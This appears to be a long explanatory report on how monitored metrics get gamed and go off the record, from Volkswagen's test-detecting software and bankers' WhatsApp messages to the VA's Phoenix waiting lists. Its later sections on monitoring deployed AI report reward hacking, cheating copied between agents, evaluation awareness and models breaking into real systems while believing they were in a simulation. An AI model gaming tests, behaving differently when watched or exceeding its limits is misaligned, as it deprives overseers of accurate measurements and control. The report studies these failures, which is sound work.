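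To learn more about the motive, researchers can vary what is at stake while keeping the observation the same. Zou's monitors for hazardous pollutants come close to this, because they mostly followed the same calendar but had no legal limit, and they showed no gap. A hospital could send the same observers on randomly chosen days, telling staff on some days that the results would count towards the ward's rating and on other days that they were only for research. If staff cleaned their hands equally often on both, the rating would not be their motive. If they cleaned them more often on the rated days, at least part of the improvement would be for the score.

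Timing also helps distinguish deliberate gaming from an ordinary reaction to being watched, because nobody can react to an observer before knowing about one. Factory workers are unlikely to notice whether a filter on a distant roof is collecting particles that day, so a dip in pollution on sampling days suggests that someone is planning around the schedule. In a hospital, researchers could announce some visits and not others. An improvement that began before the announced visits would be preparation, but one that began only when the visits started could be either a deliberate performance or an ordinary reaction.

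### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and turned the emission controls fully on during them. Regulators ran these tests in a laboratory, where a car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds while the steering wheel stays almost still, and the software used signs such as these to identify a test. On the road it turned the controls down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

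Engineers had written the two modes into the code, so this was not an innocent reaction to being watched. A system can also learn to tell tests from ordinary use without anyone programming it to, as some AI models have.

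## Moving into private and unlogged channels

When people move into an unlogged channel, there may be nothing left for the monitor to record. By contrast, a nurse who cleans her hands only when observed is still on the ward after the observer leaves, so a sensor on the dispenser can record the difference. Suppose a team in the message-scanning firm sends 1,000 messages a week and moves 400 of them to a private phone app. The scanner still records a sender, a time and a text for each of the remaining 600, and the log looks the same as it would if the team simply had less to say.

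Other kinds of gaming usually leave something to check. An investigator can compare a downgraded theft with the officer's narrative, or a false diagnosis with medical bills. A conversation on a private channel leaves no entry in the firm's log. The firm may notice a sudden drop in logged volume, but there will be no drop if the team was already using private phones before scanning began.

### Bankers' private messages

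American securities law requires financial firms to keep their staff's business messages so that regulators can read them later. Brokers must keep the messages they send and receive about their business for at least three years. Investment advisers have a narrower duty, covering matters such as recommendations and orders. *SEC Continues Focus on Off-Channel Communications* (Stark, Druehl and DeNault) identifies the provisions as Rule 17a-4(b)(4) under the Securities Exchange Act and Rule 204-2(a)(7) under the Investment Advisers Act. The duty to keep a message depends on its subject, whatever device it was sent from. If a broker texts a client about a bond, for example, her firm must keep a copy. Business messages outside the firm's archived systems are called off-channel communications.

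In December 2021 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined JPMorgan's brokerage arm $125 million for recordkeeping failures. According to the SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021), the firm admitted that from at least January 2018 to November 2020 its employees often discussed business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email. The firm preserved none of these messages. The practice was firm-wide, and employees did not hide it within the firm. Managing directors and other senior supervisors, whose job was to enforce the firm's policy, did the same on their own phones.

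During those years SEC staff sent the firm subpoenas and document requests in numerous investigations, and the firm often replied without searching its employees' personal devices. Such a reply can look complete because missing WhatsApp messages leave no visible gap in a set of official emails. But the other person in the conversation also has a copy on their phone, and an investigator who obtains it can ask why the firm did not produce its own.

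The JPMorgan findings led the SEC to investigate other firms, and it invited firms with similar problems to come forward. In August 2024 it announced settlements with another 26 firms, which agreed to pay more than $390 million in total. Only three of the 26 had reported themselves. Stark and colleagues note that these three paid less than they otherwise would have, but still had to admit the same violations and hire compliance consultants. A firm that had not yet attracted attention had a fairly weak incentive to look for missing messages, because finding them would probably cost it money.

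### Did the missing messages hide any harm?

Under a new chairman, Paul Atkins, the SEC has since criticized these cases. Its 2026 statement on enforcement results, reproduced on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties since fiscal year 2022 for failing to preserve off-channel communications, or about $24 million per action. The SEC said these and some other cases "identified no direct investor harm" and did nothing to protect investors. It also accused its previous leadership of bringing cases to "run up numbers".

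That accusation is also about a gamed metric. If outsiders judge an enforcement agency by how many cases it brings and how much it collects, the agency has a reason to prefer cases that are easy to prove. Fraud cases can take two years or more, while investigators can prove a record-keeping breach just by finding business messages on a phone that are missing from the firm's archive. So the incentive was real, although the people now describing it also have a reason to criticise their predecessors.

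The argument for bringing the cases is that investigators cannot find harm, such as fraud, if the messages that would reveal it no longer exist. JPMorgan acknowledged that it had deprived SEC staff of timely access to evidence, "in some instances permanently".

A rough calculation shows that finding no harm is weak evidence that there was none. If the missing messages concealed serious misconduct at one firm in ten, and investigators had a one-in-five chance of discovering it at each such firm, they would have a 2% chance of a discovery in any one case. Their chance of finding nothing in 95 cases would be 0.98 to the power of 95, or about 15%, even though, on average, nine or ten of the firms would be hiding misconduct. The true chance of discovery may have been lower than one in five, since the cases were about whether firms had kept the messages.

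This also does not show that the messages hid much misconduct. Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC in 2021, justified the JPMorgan case by citing the 2013 foreign exchange scandal as misconduct committed through unofficial channels. The example fits poorly, because investigators built much of their case on saved transcripts of the traders' chat rooms. The scandal is therefore weak evidence about what bankers were writing on WhatsApp several years later, though it is good evidence that records help to expose misconduct. A more informative test would be to recover private messages from a random sample of employees and check whether misconduct is more common in them than in official messages.

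The size of the penalties is also in dispute. In March 2026, a federal judge in Florida ordered the SEC to hand over information about the penalties and called its litigation tactics an "acute embarrassment" to the agency (Corso, 2026, *SEC Ordered To Release Info On Text Messaging Sweeps*).

### Patients outside the waiting list

Nobody can now count the messages missing from the banks' archives. However, investigators could count many of the missing patients at the Phoenix hospital system of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which treats former members of the armed forces, because the patients had left traces elsewhere.

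The VA introduced an electronic waiting list in 2002, knowing that some of its hospitals were keeping improvised written lists. Its later policy banned waiting lists of any other kind. If a hospital could not yet book a patient, the official wait began on the day a clerk entered the patient's name in the electronic list, so any earlier waiting did not count.

Retired physician Samuel Foote and other whistleblowers complained about delays at Phoenix, and the VA's Office of Inspector General investigated. Its *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014) found that about 1,400 veterans were on the official electronic list in April 2014, while over 3,500 more were waiting but not on it. The list therefore included fewer than three in ten of the people waiting.

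About 1,800 of the missing veterans had asked for an appointment when they enrolled. The enrolment software had put them on a report that the scheduling staff did not use. Around 600 had telephoned the hospital's helpline, whose staff printed a screenshot of each caller's details for someone else to type into the list. Another 307 were patients whom emergency doctors and others had referred to primary care. (Some veterans were in more than one group.)

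Staff shredded each printout after entering the patient in the list, because it contained personal information, so investigators could not reconstruct how long earlier callers had waited. The printouts also did not give the date of the call. One clerk told investigators that she recorded the date of contact as the day before she typed in the name. A veteran whose printout had been in a drawer for two months would then appear in the list as having called the day before.

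To estimate the effect on reported waits, VA OIG's *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (2014) randomly sampled 226 first primary care appointments from fiscal year 2013 and looked for the earliest sign that each patient wanted an appointment.

| | VA's own data | Inspector General |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 24 days | 115 days |
| Waited more than 14 days | 43% | 84% |

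On average, about four fifths of the wait was missing from the official figure. Most of the missing time fell between the veteran's request and the day someone created the appointment. At least a quarter of these patients received some care while they waited, for instance in the emergency department, so not all of them went 115 days without seeing anyone.

Even the patients on Phoenix's electronic list were mostly missing from the national data, which showed fewer than 300 veterans on it in April 2014. Officials in Washington could not have told from that count alone that it was incomplete. According to VA OIG's *Administrative Summary of Investigation* (2017), one faulty entry in May 2013 had stopped the system from transmitting 1,046 others, and nobody fixed it for almost a year. The technicians thought it unlikely that someone had done this on purpose.

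### A target that looked worse as the clinic improved

The hospital's director, Sharon Helman, had set a "Wildly Important Goal" of seeing at least 40% of new patients within 14 days of when staff created their appointment. A veteran could therefore spend five months on the waiting list, receive an appointment for ten days later, and still count toward the goal.

In February 2014 the chief of primary care, Christopher Burke, wrote to a colleague that the results made no sense. More than 1,000 patients were on the waiting list for people who could not get an appointment within 90 days, yet the hospital was reporting that it saw up to half of new patients within 14 days. He had asked whether clerks were under orders not to book appointments further ahead, and was told they were not. He guessed that they were so far behind that they filled only the next few weeks, leaving hundreds of later slots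 empty. The success rate had recently dropped from 50% to 35%, which Burke attributed to the clerks becoming more efficient at taking people off the list.

The clerk who described dating the calls gave investigators a different account. She said a program analyst had told her not to book anyone from the list unless she could find an appointment within two weeks. Either practice would raise the success rate without anyone seeing a doctor sooner.

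### What the later investigation corrected

News coverage of Phoenix in 2014 centred on "secret" waiting lists and an allegation that 40 veterans had died while waiting. Investigators reviewed the records of 3,409 patients and found 28 with clinically significant delays in care, six of whom had died. They could not conclude that the delays had caused the deaths. They also found 17 cases of poor care unrelated to delays, and 14 of those patients had died.

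The inspector general and the FBI then spent years looking for a conspiracy. They interviewed 237 current and former employees, searched more than a million emails and files, and obtained some employees' private email through legal process. In 2017 the inspector general reported finding no secret lists and no scheme by management to delay appointments or falsify waits. The report blamed the missing patients on the poorly managed rollout of the electronic list. Separately, low-level schedulers had manipulated some appointment dates, partly because they were poorly trained and did not understand the metric. Waiting times made up only about a tenth of the director's performance rating.

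People who set up a secret scheme might avoid writing about it, so a search of emails cannot rule one out. But the investigators also interviewed a large number of staff, many of whom were willing to describe bad practices, so incompetence seems a better explanation for the lists than a secret scheme. The 2014 report still found that senior managers knew about many of the unofficial lists and had not effectively fixed the delays. They were in a position to know that the waits they reported were far too short.

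### Online communities that moved after a ban

Researchers can sometimes follow people to where they moved. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) studied two communities that left Reddit, a site made up of thousands of discussion forums. The_Donald supported Donald Trump, and Reddit stopped most of the community's members from posting there in February 2020. Incels was for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate, and Reddit banned it in November 2017. Leaders of both communities set up their own public websites and encouraged members to follow.

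On Reddit, activity in each forum stopped almost completely. To measure the overall change, the researchers fitted one straight line to daily activity in the 120 days before the move and another to the 120 days after it, leaving out the 15 days on either side. Based on the gap between the lines, The_Donald's daily posts fell by about 55% and its active users by 65%. Incels' daily posts fell by 73%, measured against a line that had been rising steeply before the move.

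The totals in the paper's own data give a less clear picture of size.

| | Posts before | Posts after | People posting before | People posting after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The_Donald | 2.95 million | 2.67 million | 80,002 | 38,510 |
| Incels | 358,000 | 411,000 | 18,088 | 2,270 |

Each community lost about half of its members or more, but total posts fell by only 10% in one and rose by 15% in the other. The_Donald's posts surged late in the period, around the killing of George Floyd and the protests that followed, and show no sign of a recovery if those weeks are excluded. The researchers' method isolates the effect of the ban better than the totals do, but the totals are needed to measure how much these communities were writing.

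People who moved were already more active than average, which explains why posts per person rose. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues matched 8,651 members of The_Donald by username and found that they typically posted about 40% less on the new site than on Reddit. The most active 25% cut their posting to about a quarter of its earlier level.

Tone changed in only one of the communities. The researchers used software to score how rude or disrespectful posts were when they mentioned the group's usual targets, such as Democrats or feminism. In The_Donald, the share of these posts with a high toxicity score rose by 42% just after the move and then declined slowly. It also rose by about 32% among the matched members, so the change was not just due to milder members staying behind. There was no significant change in Incels. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that The_Donald became more toxic because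 Reddit's moderators no longer had power over it.

It is unclear whether the ban reduced total abuse, because mentions of the usual targets also became 44% less common in The_Donald just after the move. The study also followed each community to only one destination. Some Incels members reportedly went to another Reddit forum, and others may have left for private channels. If the leaders had chosen a private messaging app instead of a public website, Reddit's figures would have looked the same, but the researchers would have found it far harder to learn what happened next.

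### Useful work behind a curtain

People hide improvements as well as misconduct. In *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), Ethan Bernstein studied a huge mobile-phone factory in China where managers could see across the production floor. He placed student researchers on the lines as ordinary workers. They learned that workers had found quicker ways to do some tasks but went back to the official method when a manager came near. Explaining the improvements would have taken time, and the workers expected trouble for breaking the rules.

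Bernstein then had some of the lines curtained off and compared their output with that of the open lines. Output behind the curtains rose by 10% to 15%, and the gain lasted. Workers out of sight could try out ideas together, swap tasks when someone fell behind and stop performing for visitors. The open floor had therefore given managers a misleading picture, because the workers they saw following the official method were producing less as a result.

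The result comes from one factory and a small number of lines, and the curtains may have helped partly by reducing distractions. The privacy was also limited, since workers could still see one another and the factory still counted what each line produced. Managers would have noticed if the new methods had slowed a line down. At Phoenix, by contrast, what went off the record included how long each patient had waited, which was the result that mattered. Hidden methods are much less worrying when the organisation reliably measures their results.

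### AI tools the employer has not approved

Unapproved use of AI at work resembles both the bank and factory cases. An employee who pastes a contract into a chatbot through a personal account may work faster and better, but may also be giving confidential information to an outside company. The employer's system records neither the improvement nor the disclosure.

Surveys suggest that hidden use of AI at work was already common in 2025. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Among employees, 57% said they hid their use of AI and presented AI-generated work as their own, and almost half said they had used AI in ways that broke their employer's policies. In a survey of about 2,000 British employees that Microsoft published in October 2025, 71% said they had used unapproved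 consumer AI tools at work, and 51% said they did so every week.

These questions measure different things, because an employee can hide the use of a tool the company pays for, or openly use one that nobody has approved. "Unapproved" may mean that the employer has banned the tool or only that it has never considered it, and many employees may not know which. Microsoft sells approved AI tools to employers, so it benefits when unapproved use looks widespread. But people may be reluctant to admit breaking rules, which would make the true figures higher than reported. The surveys are good evidence that a great deal of AI use goes unrecorded, but they don't measure how much occurs at any particular employer.

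Unapproved use also distorts token leaderboards, because someone who does useful work through a personal account adds nothing to their count.

### What pushes people off the record

Convenience probably explains most of the bankers' messages. Clients and colleagues were already on WhatsApp, and the bankers broke the rule in front of their supervisors, which people who are afraid of discovery do not usually do. Convenience is also a reason people use unapproved AI tools. In Microsoft's survey, 41% of those using such tools said they were used to them from their private lives, and 28% said their employer offered no approved alternative.

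Fear works differently because it affects the messages a monitor most needs. In Washington, D.C., some of the pressure over how police classified offences reportedly came by phone, and a phone call is harder to prove than an email. The Chinese factory workers were also afraid, though what they hid was good for the factory. An employer that sees people avoiding the log cannot tell from that alone whether they have done something wrong.

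People also work outside the recorded system when the official route is slow. Until early 2013, staff who enrolled new patients at Phoenix booked each patient's first appointment directly, however far ahead it was. They then began giving each veteran a card with the helpline's number instead. Helpline staff could book appointments until April 2013, when they lost that power because doctors had complained about scheduling errors. After that, a helpline worker printed the caller's details, another employee collected the printout, someone typed the name into the electronic list, and a clerk eventually called the veteran back.

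About three people were regularly responsible for the last two steps. One of them, a supervisor who also had to train new clerks, told her superiors for about a year that she could not keep up. In the autumn of 2013 the department lost around 23 clerks, and for a month nobody worked on the list at all. VA OIG also blamed the inaccurate waiting times on an outdated scheduling system and rising demand. To make its schedule more accurate, the hospital had stopped letting the helpline book appointments, and as a result the requests of hundreds of veterans who had called were recorded only on paper.

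## When AI systems are what is being monitored

Much of what an AI model does after release is missing from its provider's records, just as requests left on printouts in Phoenix were missing from the official waiting list. The provider tests the model before release but cannot anticipate everything people will ask of it, and the model may respond differently each time it gets the same request. Many providers therefore also monitor their models in use.

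### What providers measure after release

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) surveys current practice for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It draws on 87 papers and on three workshops in 2025 with more than 200 participants. It describes monitoring as covering whether a system still works and stays online, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with laws and policies, and its wider effects on people. The paper describes problems but sets no requirements. Workshop participants complained that they had no agreed standards to monitor against.

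User complaints are the easiest signal to collect, but one workshop participant warned that most people ignore pop-up surveys and that those who answer tend to be unhappy. Users also cannot report mistakes they have not noticed. Counts of incidents (events in which a system caused or nearly caused harm) depend heavily on news coverage, so a rise may only reflect greater interest from journalists. Each public database also has its own criteria for what to include.

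Providers can also have software flag suspect conversations, or have people or other AI models read a sample. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI combines flagging with review. It uses AI models to find conversations in which the user's mood worsened, then to assess whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain it. In one case, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete some data, without making clear how much. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows, and the user came back annoyed that all the data had gone. A reviewing model given only the request and the code could easily have missed the problem.

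Conversations in which the mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain a breach of OpenAI's published rules for its models. That helps in finding breaches, but most of them may still be in other conversations. Suppose the mood worsens in 5,000 of 100,000 conversations, and 2% of these contain a breach, compared with 1% of the rest. If the judges checked only those 5,000, they would find at most 100 breaches and miss the other 950. Some users in the unchecked conversations might be happy because, for instance, the model had flattered them.

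Sheahan notes that OpenAI does not use mood as a target. This seems wise, since a model trained to keep users cheerful might give the same bad advice more pleasantly. Newer judges were better at finding problems that human experts had identified. A provider that upgrades its judge will therefore raise the recording rate r, and its count of breaches may rise even though the monitored model has not changed.

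### Where coverage ends

OpenAI's judges read only conversations from users whose settings allow it. Many business customers have stricter terms, and the provider may keep none of their conversations or be barred from sharing what it learns from them. If another company builds a product on the model, the provider may not know what the product is for unless that company monitors how it is used and shares that information. Similarly, an employer that monitors its approved AI tools misses what staff do with AI on personal accounts.

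Monitoring coverage is weakest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer receives no log of what a downloaded copy does and cannot recall the copy. Users can also retrain it, so it may behave differently from the version the developer tested.

Suppose a model breaches its provider's rules 1,000 times a week: 600 times in the provider's own app, 250 times at businesses whose conversations the provider does not keep, and 150 times in downloaded copies. If half of the app's users allow review, the provider can review 300 breaches, and a judge that catches 70% of them will record 210. Now suppose customers who account for 200 of the app's breaches switch to a contract under which the provider keeps none of their conversations. The provider can then review half of the app's remaining 400 breaches, and the judge records 140. The recorded count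 has fallen by a third, although the model behaves as before and nobody tried to hide anything.

Some failures also involve systems from more than one provider. If one company's AI agent (a model that carries out tasks using tools such as a web browser or code editor) orders goods from another company's agent, each provider may have a log of only its own side of the transaction.

### The legal duty to monitor

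Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software for recruitment or credit scoring, to monitor them after release. Providers must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its lifetime, so only waiting for complaints would probably not be enough. The data may come from deployers, the organisations that use the system, or from other sources. Where relevant, providers must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. The duty does not cover sensitive operational data held by law-enforcement agencies, even though a mistake there could lead to someone being wrongly detained.

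Each provider writes its own monitoring plan. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, requires the European Commission to publish guidance and a template for these plans by 2 September 2027. It also delayed the requirements that the monitoring is supposed to check, which will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It is therefore too early to judge how well the monitoring duty works.

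Providers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents, so they supply a count that reflects badly on them. The Commission's AI Office will receive these reports directly in some cases, such as when one company makes both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. The office can order such companies to give it access to their systems and to retain data it needs, which could let it see some records that a provider would otherwise delete.

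General-purpose models have separate rules, which the European Commission could enforce from August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Those that follow the code's safety chapter must, among other things, monitor their models after release and track and report incidents, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable but must define the limits in advance, which makes it harder to relax a limit once a model has exceeded it.

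### Reward hacking

An AI system can also game the metric itself through reward hacking, which means earning a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading, without doing the task properly. Suppose a developer asks an agent to write a program that calculates postage, and one of the tests checks that a 3 kg parcel costs £8. An agent that writes "if the weight is 3, answer 8" will pass this test, but the program will be useless for other parcels. The contractors in Texarkana did much the same when they taught pupils the answers to test items. Reward hacking matters partly because developers train models by rewarding high scores, and the training can reinforce any shortcut that earns one.

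Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured cheating with programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. Every correct program failed that test, so a perfect score was a sign of cheating. The instructions prohibited tampering with the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated, and an ordinary scoring system would have recorded their cheats as successes. This figure is not an estimate of how often agents would cheat in ordinary work, where an honest program can usually pass.

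### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid then put agents into teams of 4 or 16 that could read a shared record of one another's code. An automatic label marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and as rejected if it didn't. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated. The main reason was apparently a statement in the team instructions that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave this statement to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 cheated when Vaid removed it from the team instructions.

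In the team experiment, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Some of that gap could arise because certain problems are easier to cheat on, which would make both an agent and its teammates more likely to cheat. To avoid this confound, a further experiment varied how many accepted cheats the record contained. It used several OpenAI models, with 78 agents for each figure below.

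| Accepted cheats in the record | gpt-5.6-luna | gpt-4.1 | gpt-5.6-terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% cheated | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did not follow this pattern and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so how the models rank may depend on the setting.

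In one experiment, rejecting cheats did not stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, cheated themselves. Agents seem to treat an "accepted" label as permission, since they copied the same code more often with the label than without it. But they can learn even from a rejected cheat how to pass a test that no program can pass without cheating. A monitor can therefore record almost every violation and still fail to contain them if it leaves the offending code where other agents can read it.

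Warnings worked better if they came early. When the record did not label the cheat, a warning in the team chat from an honest agent cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. Once the record had marked a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Vaid also tested whether the habit carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents who had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those who had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the cheating rates were 39% and 32%.

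The largest experiment used networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. On one problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. When the honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

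The study's total of 20,111 agents counts each agent once for every round it worked. Most of the experiments used a single model, and all the tasks were programming problems. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The results do not show how often cheating starts or spreads in commercial use, but they do show that a developer who tests agents one at a time can badly underestimate how much the same model will cheat in a team.

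### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It distorts the results if the model then behaves differently, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. OpenAI has acknowledged that this awareness has affected the results of some behavioural tests.

The easiest way to measure whether a model recognises tests is to count how often its written reasoning mentions that it may be in one. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that this rate rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late version of one OpenAI model from the same training run. These counts give a minimum, because a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it.

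Developers therefore also examine the patterns of activity inside a model. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which describes the model's safety tests and their results, reports that the model mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models did. Its internal activity also seemed largely to distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic had so far found only modest effects on behaviour. The card for the more capable Mythos 5 also reports significant awareness of being tested, which the model does not always put into words, and Anthropic introduced more detailed measurements of this awareness.

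Evaluators can disregard a result they suspect is unrepresentative. Anthropic withheld the full results of tests that gave Claude Haiku 4.5 an opportunity to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime (system card, quoted in Willison, 2025). The model had often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests, and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour in them to be representative.

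Evaluators can also roughly correct the measured rate of misbehaviour to account for tests the model recognises. Suppose a model recognises the test in 80% of runs and misbehaves in 1% of all runs. If it always behaves well when it recognises a test, all the misbehaviour comes from the other 20% of runs, where the rate is 5%. If it recognises only 20% of tests, the corrected rate is 1.25%. Nobody can measure the recognition rate exactly, and the correction will be too large if recognising a test makes little difference to the model's behaviour.

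Researchers can test that difference by suppressing the internal patterns linked to suspicion and rerunning the same tests. According to the Longterm Wiki, which summarises other people's research, Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Remarks about being tested fell from 80% to between 0% and 40%, while misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. If the summary is accurate, the original score of 0% understated the model's misaligned behaviour, although suppressing parts of a model could also change its behaviour in other ways.

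A model can also mistake real use for a test. In a September 2026 assessment of incidents in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic reported that models broke into real outside systems after being told they were in a simulation. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cited uncertainty after these incidents and raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned behaviour will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low".

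More realistic tests should reduce both kinds of mistake. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* proposes simulating a model's everyday use to estimate how often it will misbehave after release, partly because ordinary test suites may be too narrow. Limited real use can reveal more. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving staff access to a model built for long tasks. The staff encountered new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed, so the company paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

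### What carries over from human cases

The identity M = N × s × r applies to both a model's violations and a bank's missing messages. Scores create similar problems whether they affect a model's training or an employee's bonus. Research that Vaid reviews suggests that penalising one monitored signal can move a model's behaviour elsewhere, as it can with people. A model's written reasoning can leave out the real cause of what it did, so asking it to explain itself has limits like those of asking a worker who has mistaken the measure for the goal.

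The AI provider also has a reason to want a clean metric, because reporting few incidents makes it look safer to customers and regulators, regardless of how its model behaves. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe named Goodhart's law as a major challenge and asked how anyone could trust companies to monitor their own compliance.

The main advantage with AI is that a developer can copy a system and run it again. A hospital cannot send a nurse back to the same patient with no memory of the first visit and no observer in the room. A developer can give a model the same task 1,000 times with a hint that it is a test and 1,000 times without. If the model misbehaves in 20 of the first set and 40 of the second, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Belot and Schröder's coin experiment was too small to settle whether strict checks reduced mistakes,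 whereas Vaid could change a single label and rerun his own experiment with new agents.

Copying a model also copies its flaws, so a flaw can appear at every customer on the day of release, whereas a nurse's bad habit affects one ward. Repeated runs show only how one version behaves in the situations the developer thought to include, and a provider cannot replay a customer's conversation that it did not keep.

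## Statistical signs that a metric is being gamed

A hospital or police force cannot rerun events as the developer of an AI model can, so it has only the records of what happened. Gaming often leaves patterns in these records, and the organisation already holds most of the data needed to look for them. But the same patterns can have innocent causes, so an analyst who finds one still has to work out what produced it.

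### A metric that stops tracking its goal

If people can easily game a metric, it should become a worse guide to the real goal once they have a reason to game it. *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures* (Courty and Marschke, 2008) turns this idea into a test. An analyst calculates how closely the metric and the goal move together across offices, firms or periods, before and after the metric becomes a target. A weaker relationship afterwards suggests that the metric is distorted, meaning that people can raise it without raising the goal to match.

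Sloof and van Praag (2008), in *The Degradation of Distorted Performance Measures*, set out the underlying model in equations. Simplified to a single metric, it is

metric = (ν + η) × e + w × g + luck

value = ν × e − ζ × g + luck

In this model, e is useful effort and g is effort that only raises the metric. A unit of e is worth ν to the organisation, and the metric misvalues it by η. A unit of g adds w to the metric and does harm of ζ. All four quantities can differ between offices. The worker's disutility from each kind of effort is half its square, so with a reward of β per unit of the metric, the worker chooses e = β(ν + η) and g = βw. The full model also has a second metric and a kind of effort that both metrics value correctly. As β rises, scores rise faster in offices where the metric is easy to pad, for reasons unrelated to those offices' value.

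In this example, four job-training offices, A to D, do useful work worth 4, 6, 8 and 10. They would do this work with or without a bonus, and at first the metric measures it exactly. The government then introduces a bonus with β = 1. Padding is easy at A and D, where w = 3, and hard at B and C, where w = 1, so it adds 9 to the scores of A and D and 1 to those of B and C. The last column assumes that each unit of padding effort also reduces the value to the organisation by one unit (ζ = 1).

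| Office | Score and value before | Score after | Value after, harmless padding | Value after, harmful padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 13 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| C | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| D | 10 | 19 | 10 | 7 |

Office A, the worst of the four, now has the second-highest score. The correlation between score and value drops from 1 to 0.49 if padding is harmless and to 0.09 if it is harmful. The covariance, which also depends on how widely the scores and values vary, helps distinguish the two cases because it stays at 5 if padding is harmless and falls to 1 if it is harmful. In the model, a fall in covariance is evidence of harmful padding as long as incentives have not become weaker overall.

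Courty and Marschke applied the test to a US federal job-training programme that rewarded local agencies when their trainees found work. In the early 1990s the programme began measuring employment three months after an agency discharged a trainee, instead of on the day of discharge. A chapter in Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues (2011), *The Performance of Performance Standards*, reports "some evidence" that the new measures became less closely related to the programme's goal after they were introduced. One possible reason is that agencies could keep a trainee in work until the follow-up date with short-term help, such as a transport allowance, that did little for the trainee's long-term earnings. Others have called the support for distortion weak, so the study is more useful as an example of the method than as evidence about these measures.

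The test also needs data on the real goal for the same offices before and after the change. Many organisations use a metric because they lack such data.

### The same test with a comparison group

For listed companies, analysts can use shareholder returns as the goal. Sloof and van Praag (2014), in *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures*, studied companies that began to base executives' bonuses on Economic Value Added, which is roughly a company's operating profit after tax minus a charge for the capital it uses. A company with $15 million in profit, $100 million in capital and a 10% charge would score $5 million.

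One study compared 34 companies that adopted the measure with 34 others of similar size in the same industries, over eight years before and after adoption. The correlation between yearly changes in the measure and relative shareholder returns fell from 0.30 to 0.07 among adopters and rose from 0.01 to 0.10 in the comparison group.

The starting values are suspiciously far apart. Companies may have chosen the measure because it had recently tracked their returns well, which could have been partly luck. If so, the correlation would have fallen through regression to the mean even without gaming. Sloof and van Praag therefore formed 31 new pairs with similar correlations before adoption. The correlation fell from 0.23 to 0.01 among adopters and from 0.24 to 0.17 in the comparison group. The difference between these changes was 0.16, compared with 0.32 in the first set of pairs, so regression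 to the mean may explain about half of the original result. When they used ten years on either side of adoption, the difference was only 0.09, which could be due to chance.

Sloof and van Praag also conclude that executives gamed the measure at their companies' expense, because its covariance with returns fell relative to the comparison group, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the first set of pairs, the adopters' covariance fell from 1.7 to 0.9, which was not statistically significant, while the comparison companies' rose from 1.0 to 4.3. Most of the relative fall is therefore due to the rise at companies that never used the measure. The study gives fairly good evidence that the measure became less informative, but much less evidence that using it did harm. Sloof and van Praag point out that the measure may still be better than the alternatives.

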